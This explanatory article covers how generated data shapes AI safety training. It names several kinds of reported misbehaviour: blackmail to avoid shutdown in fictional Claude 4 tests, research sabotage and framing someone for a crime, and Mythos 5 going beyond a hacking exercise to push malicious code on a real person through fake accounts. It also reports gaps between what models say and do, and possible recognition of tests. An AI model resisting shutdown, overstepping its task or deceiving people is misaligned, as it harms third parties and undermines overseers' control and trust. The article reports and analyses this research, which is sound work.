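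They also tested neural networks on adding three handwritten digits, where 9 was the rarest digit. A network that processed each digit separately and then combined the results did well on combinations that were not in its training data. One that processed all three images together did much worse. When they introduced symbols that each appeared only once in training, a network could add two of them correctly only if it had memorised them and could also combine them.

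A developer may therefore not need examples of all 13.7 million pairs of the 5,230 conditions. But unlike digits in a sum, diseases, treatments and legal provisions often affect each other, and developers most need examples of the pairs that interact.

### Safety training that starts from a written document

Developers also generate data to teach models how to behave. Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, has a constitution that describes the character and values it wants Claude to have. Parts of its safety training use dialogues, stories and other documents that a language model generates from the constitution. Here, it is the reference text, and an atypical case is a situation that the generated examples don't resemble.

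Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) examine a failure of this kind in *Teaching Claude Why*. In fictional tests where Anthropic's Claude 4 models had autonomous access to tools, they sometimes blackmailed an engineer to avoid being shut down. At the time, nearly all of Anthropic's training against harmful behaviour consisted of conversations without tools. Kutasov and colleagues conclude that the failure came mainly from this gap. They suggest that where safety training gave too little guidance, the models fell back on what they had learned earlier, including stories about rogue AI.

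The evidence is indirect but fairly good. Filling the gap reduced the bad behaviour, and later reinforcement learning didn't bring it back, which counts against the idea that rewards had caused it. Even adding descriptions of unused tools and more varied instructions to ordinary harmful-request conversations sped up improvement on the tests. Still, filling the gap may have worked without addressing the original cause.

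### Reasons worked better than examples of good behaviour

The most obvious remedy is to generate the missing cases. Kutasov and colleagues had Claude write thousands of scenarios in which an AI has a strong goal and an unethical way to achieve it, and kept only responses that avoided acting unethically. They trained Claude Sonnet 4 on these and on several alternatives, then measured how often it misbehaved in tests of blackmail, research sabotage and framing someone for a crime.

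| Added training data | Amount (tokens) | Misbehaviour |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 22% |
| Similar scenarios, in which the AI behaves well | 30 million | 15% |
| Similar scenarios, in which it also discusses its values | about 30 million | about 3% |
| More scenarios of the same kind | 85 million | about 1% |
| Advice to users who face ethical dilemmas | 3 million | about 1% |

Examples of the right behaviour helped surprisingly little, although they closely resembled the test. Responses that also explained the ethical reasons helped far more. The result was similar when every dataset had 8,000 conversations, so the difference wasn't due to the amount of data.

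The last row is the strongest evidence that principles can generalise. In these conversations the AI only advises a user who faces a dilemma, whereas in the tests the AI itself has to act. The model trained on them also did better on a broader assessment of misbehaviour than the models trained on scenarios similar to the test.

Dilemmas alone weren't enough. Claude produced the final answers by rewriting its drafts with the relevant section of the constitution in view, and without that step the misbehaviour rate was 19%. Keeping close to the text helped here, although in medicine, checking cases strictly against a reference text can remove realistic exceptions. One plausible reason for the difference is that the constitution contains principles that apply to new situations, while a list of symptoms is little help with a patient who lacks them.

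Documents and stories generated from the constitution also helped. In another experiment, they reduced the rate of blackmail from 65% to 19%, although the stories weren't about blackmail.

Training on scenarios similar to the test, by contrast, produced misleading scores. Claude Sonnet 4.5 almost stopped blackmailing people in the tests after this training, but in very different situations it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which was trained with the newer methods. A developer who looked only at the blackmail test would have missed this, much as developers miss a medical model's weaknesses when they test it on data from the same source as its training data.

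### Ambiguous situations, conflicting rules and later training

The advice conversations covered ethically ambiguous situations. The three tests set an assigned goal against an ethical limit, but they are less ambiguous, since blackmail is plainly wrong. Kutasov and colleagues don't report separate results for cases in which two principles of the constitution conflict, so the low rates shouldn't be taken as evidence about those cases. All the results come from one company testing its own models, mostly small and medium-sized ones. Kutasov and colleagues also state that they cannot rule out harmful behaviour in scenarios their tests don't cover.

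Whether the improvement lasts depends on the training that follows. In Kutasov and colleagues' experiment, the improvement survived reinforcement learning, but they had chosen training environments that targeted harmful behaviour. Surviving that training is an easier test than surviving a long period of training on unrelated work.

In *Alignment midtraining for animals*, Brazilek and Tidmarsh (2026) did use unrelated training. They wanted to make the 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1 more considerate towards animals. Their template combined institutions, subjects and document types, and a language model turned the combinations into about 2,500 reports that presented concern for animals as part of good decision-making. For comparison, they trained another copy of the model on questions and answers with a similar message.

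| Further training on unrelated examples | Trained on documents | Trained on questions and answers |
|---|---|---|
| None | 76.8% | 40.4% |
| 2,500 | 47.9% | 41.7% |
| 5,000 | 52.2% | 51.7% |

The scores come from 26 questions about animal welfare that were designed to differ from the training data. The documents worked much better at first, but this advantage disappeared after 5,000 unrelated examples. The comparison was also uneven because the model trained on documents learned from about 27 times as many relevant tokens.

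The effect extended to people, who never appeared in the animal documents. A model trained on those documents showed more compassion towards people than one trained on documents about urban density, and the difference remained after some further training. The animal documents were more repetitive than the questions and answers, so varied wording was evidently not necessary for the value to carry over to new situations. The study was small, though, and another language model graded the answers without any check against human graders.

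### An attack that the model itself called harmful

Long tasks are harder to cover with generated conversations, and the best-documented recent failure occurred in one. In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, gave Anthropic's Mythos 5 a hacking exercise in a simulated network. Mythos 5 went beyond the exercise, tried to get malicious code into a real person's software project, and created fake accounts to pressure that person into accepting it. AISI (2026) reports that no real-world harm resulted.

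The conditions were unusually permissive because the model had internet access and its usual safeguards against hacking were off, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). The model took actions outside the exercise in 9 of 43 runs.

In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) replayed the incident in a simulation for AISI. The model resumed its task from a summary of earlier work, which they edited to include up to 16 statements that the project's owner was a real person with no part in the exercise, or that the internet was real. They then either let the model continue or asked it directly about the situation.

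With about four additions, Mythos 5 began to answer more often than not that an attack would be harmful and outside the exercise. But even with all 16 additions, it still carried out, attempted or prepared an attack in all 25 replays. Adding a section that explicitly told it not to attack reduced this to 3 of 25, which is still serious given the direct prohibition.

Five of the six other models in the main comparison also often attacked in situations where they said, when asked, that attacking would harm a real person. The size of this gap between what the models said and what they did depended on how the question was worded. When they were asked only whether the project's owner was real, the gap was clear in three models, including Mythos 5.

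The team also built 100 new simulated exercises to see whether the incident was a one-off. Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider in 60% of runs, compared with 32% for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and 8% or less for six other models. Newer Anthropic models did so in at most 1% of runs, but they were also much more likely to suspect that someone was testing their conduct, so the improvement may partly reflect better recognition of tests. GPT-6 Astra's result is hard to interpret because its reasoning described its tool results as fabricated in 89% of its runs.

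If a model answers a question correctly but does the wrong thing in a long task, its safety training may have covered conversations better than long tasks. Järviniemi and colleagues mention this uneven generalisation as a possible cause. But Anthropic had been using the methods in *Teaching Claude Why* since Claude Opus 4.5, well before it released Mythos 5 in June 2026, so the earlier shortage of training with tools is not an obvious explanation.

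Järviniemi and colleagues also suggest that training may have favoured reasoning that allows the model to complete a task, whether or not the evidence supports that reasoning. When asked whether the project's owner was real, Mythos 5 often gave bad reasons for thinking the person was simulated. For example, it cited a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant, which many human programmers keep. Every clearly invalid reason they found supported the conclusion that the owner was simulated, and therefore that the attack was acceptable. If the model had only lacked examples of such situations, there would be less reason to expect all its errors to support the same conclusion. They did not have the details of the model's training, so they could not test either explanation, and their results do not show that generated training data caused the attack.
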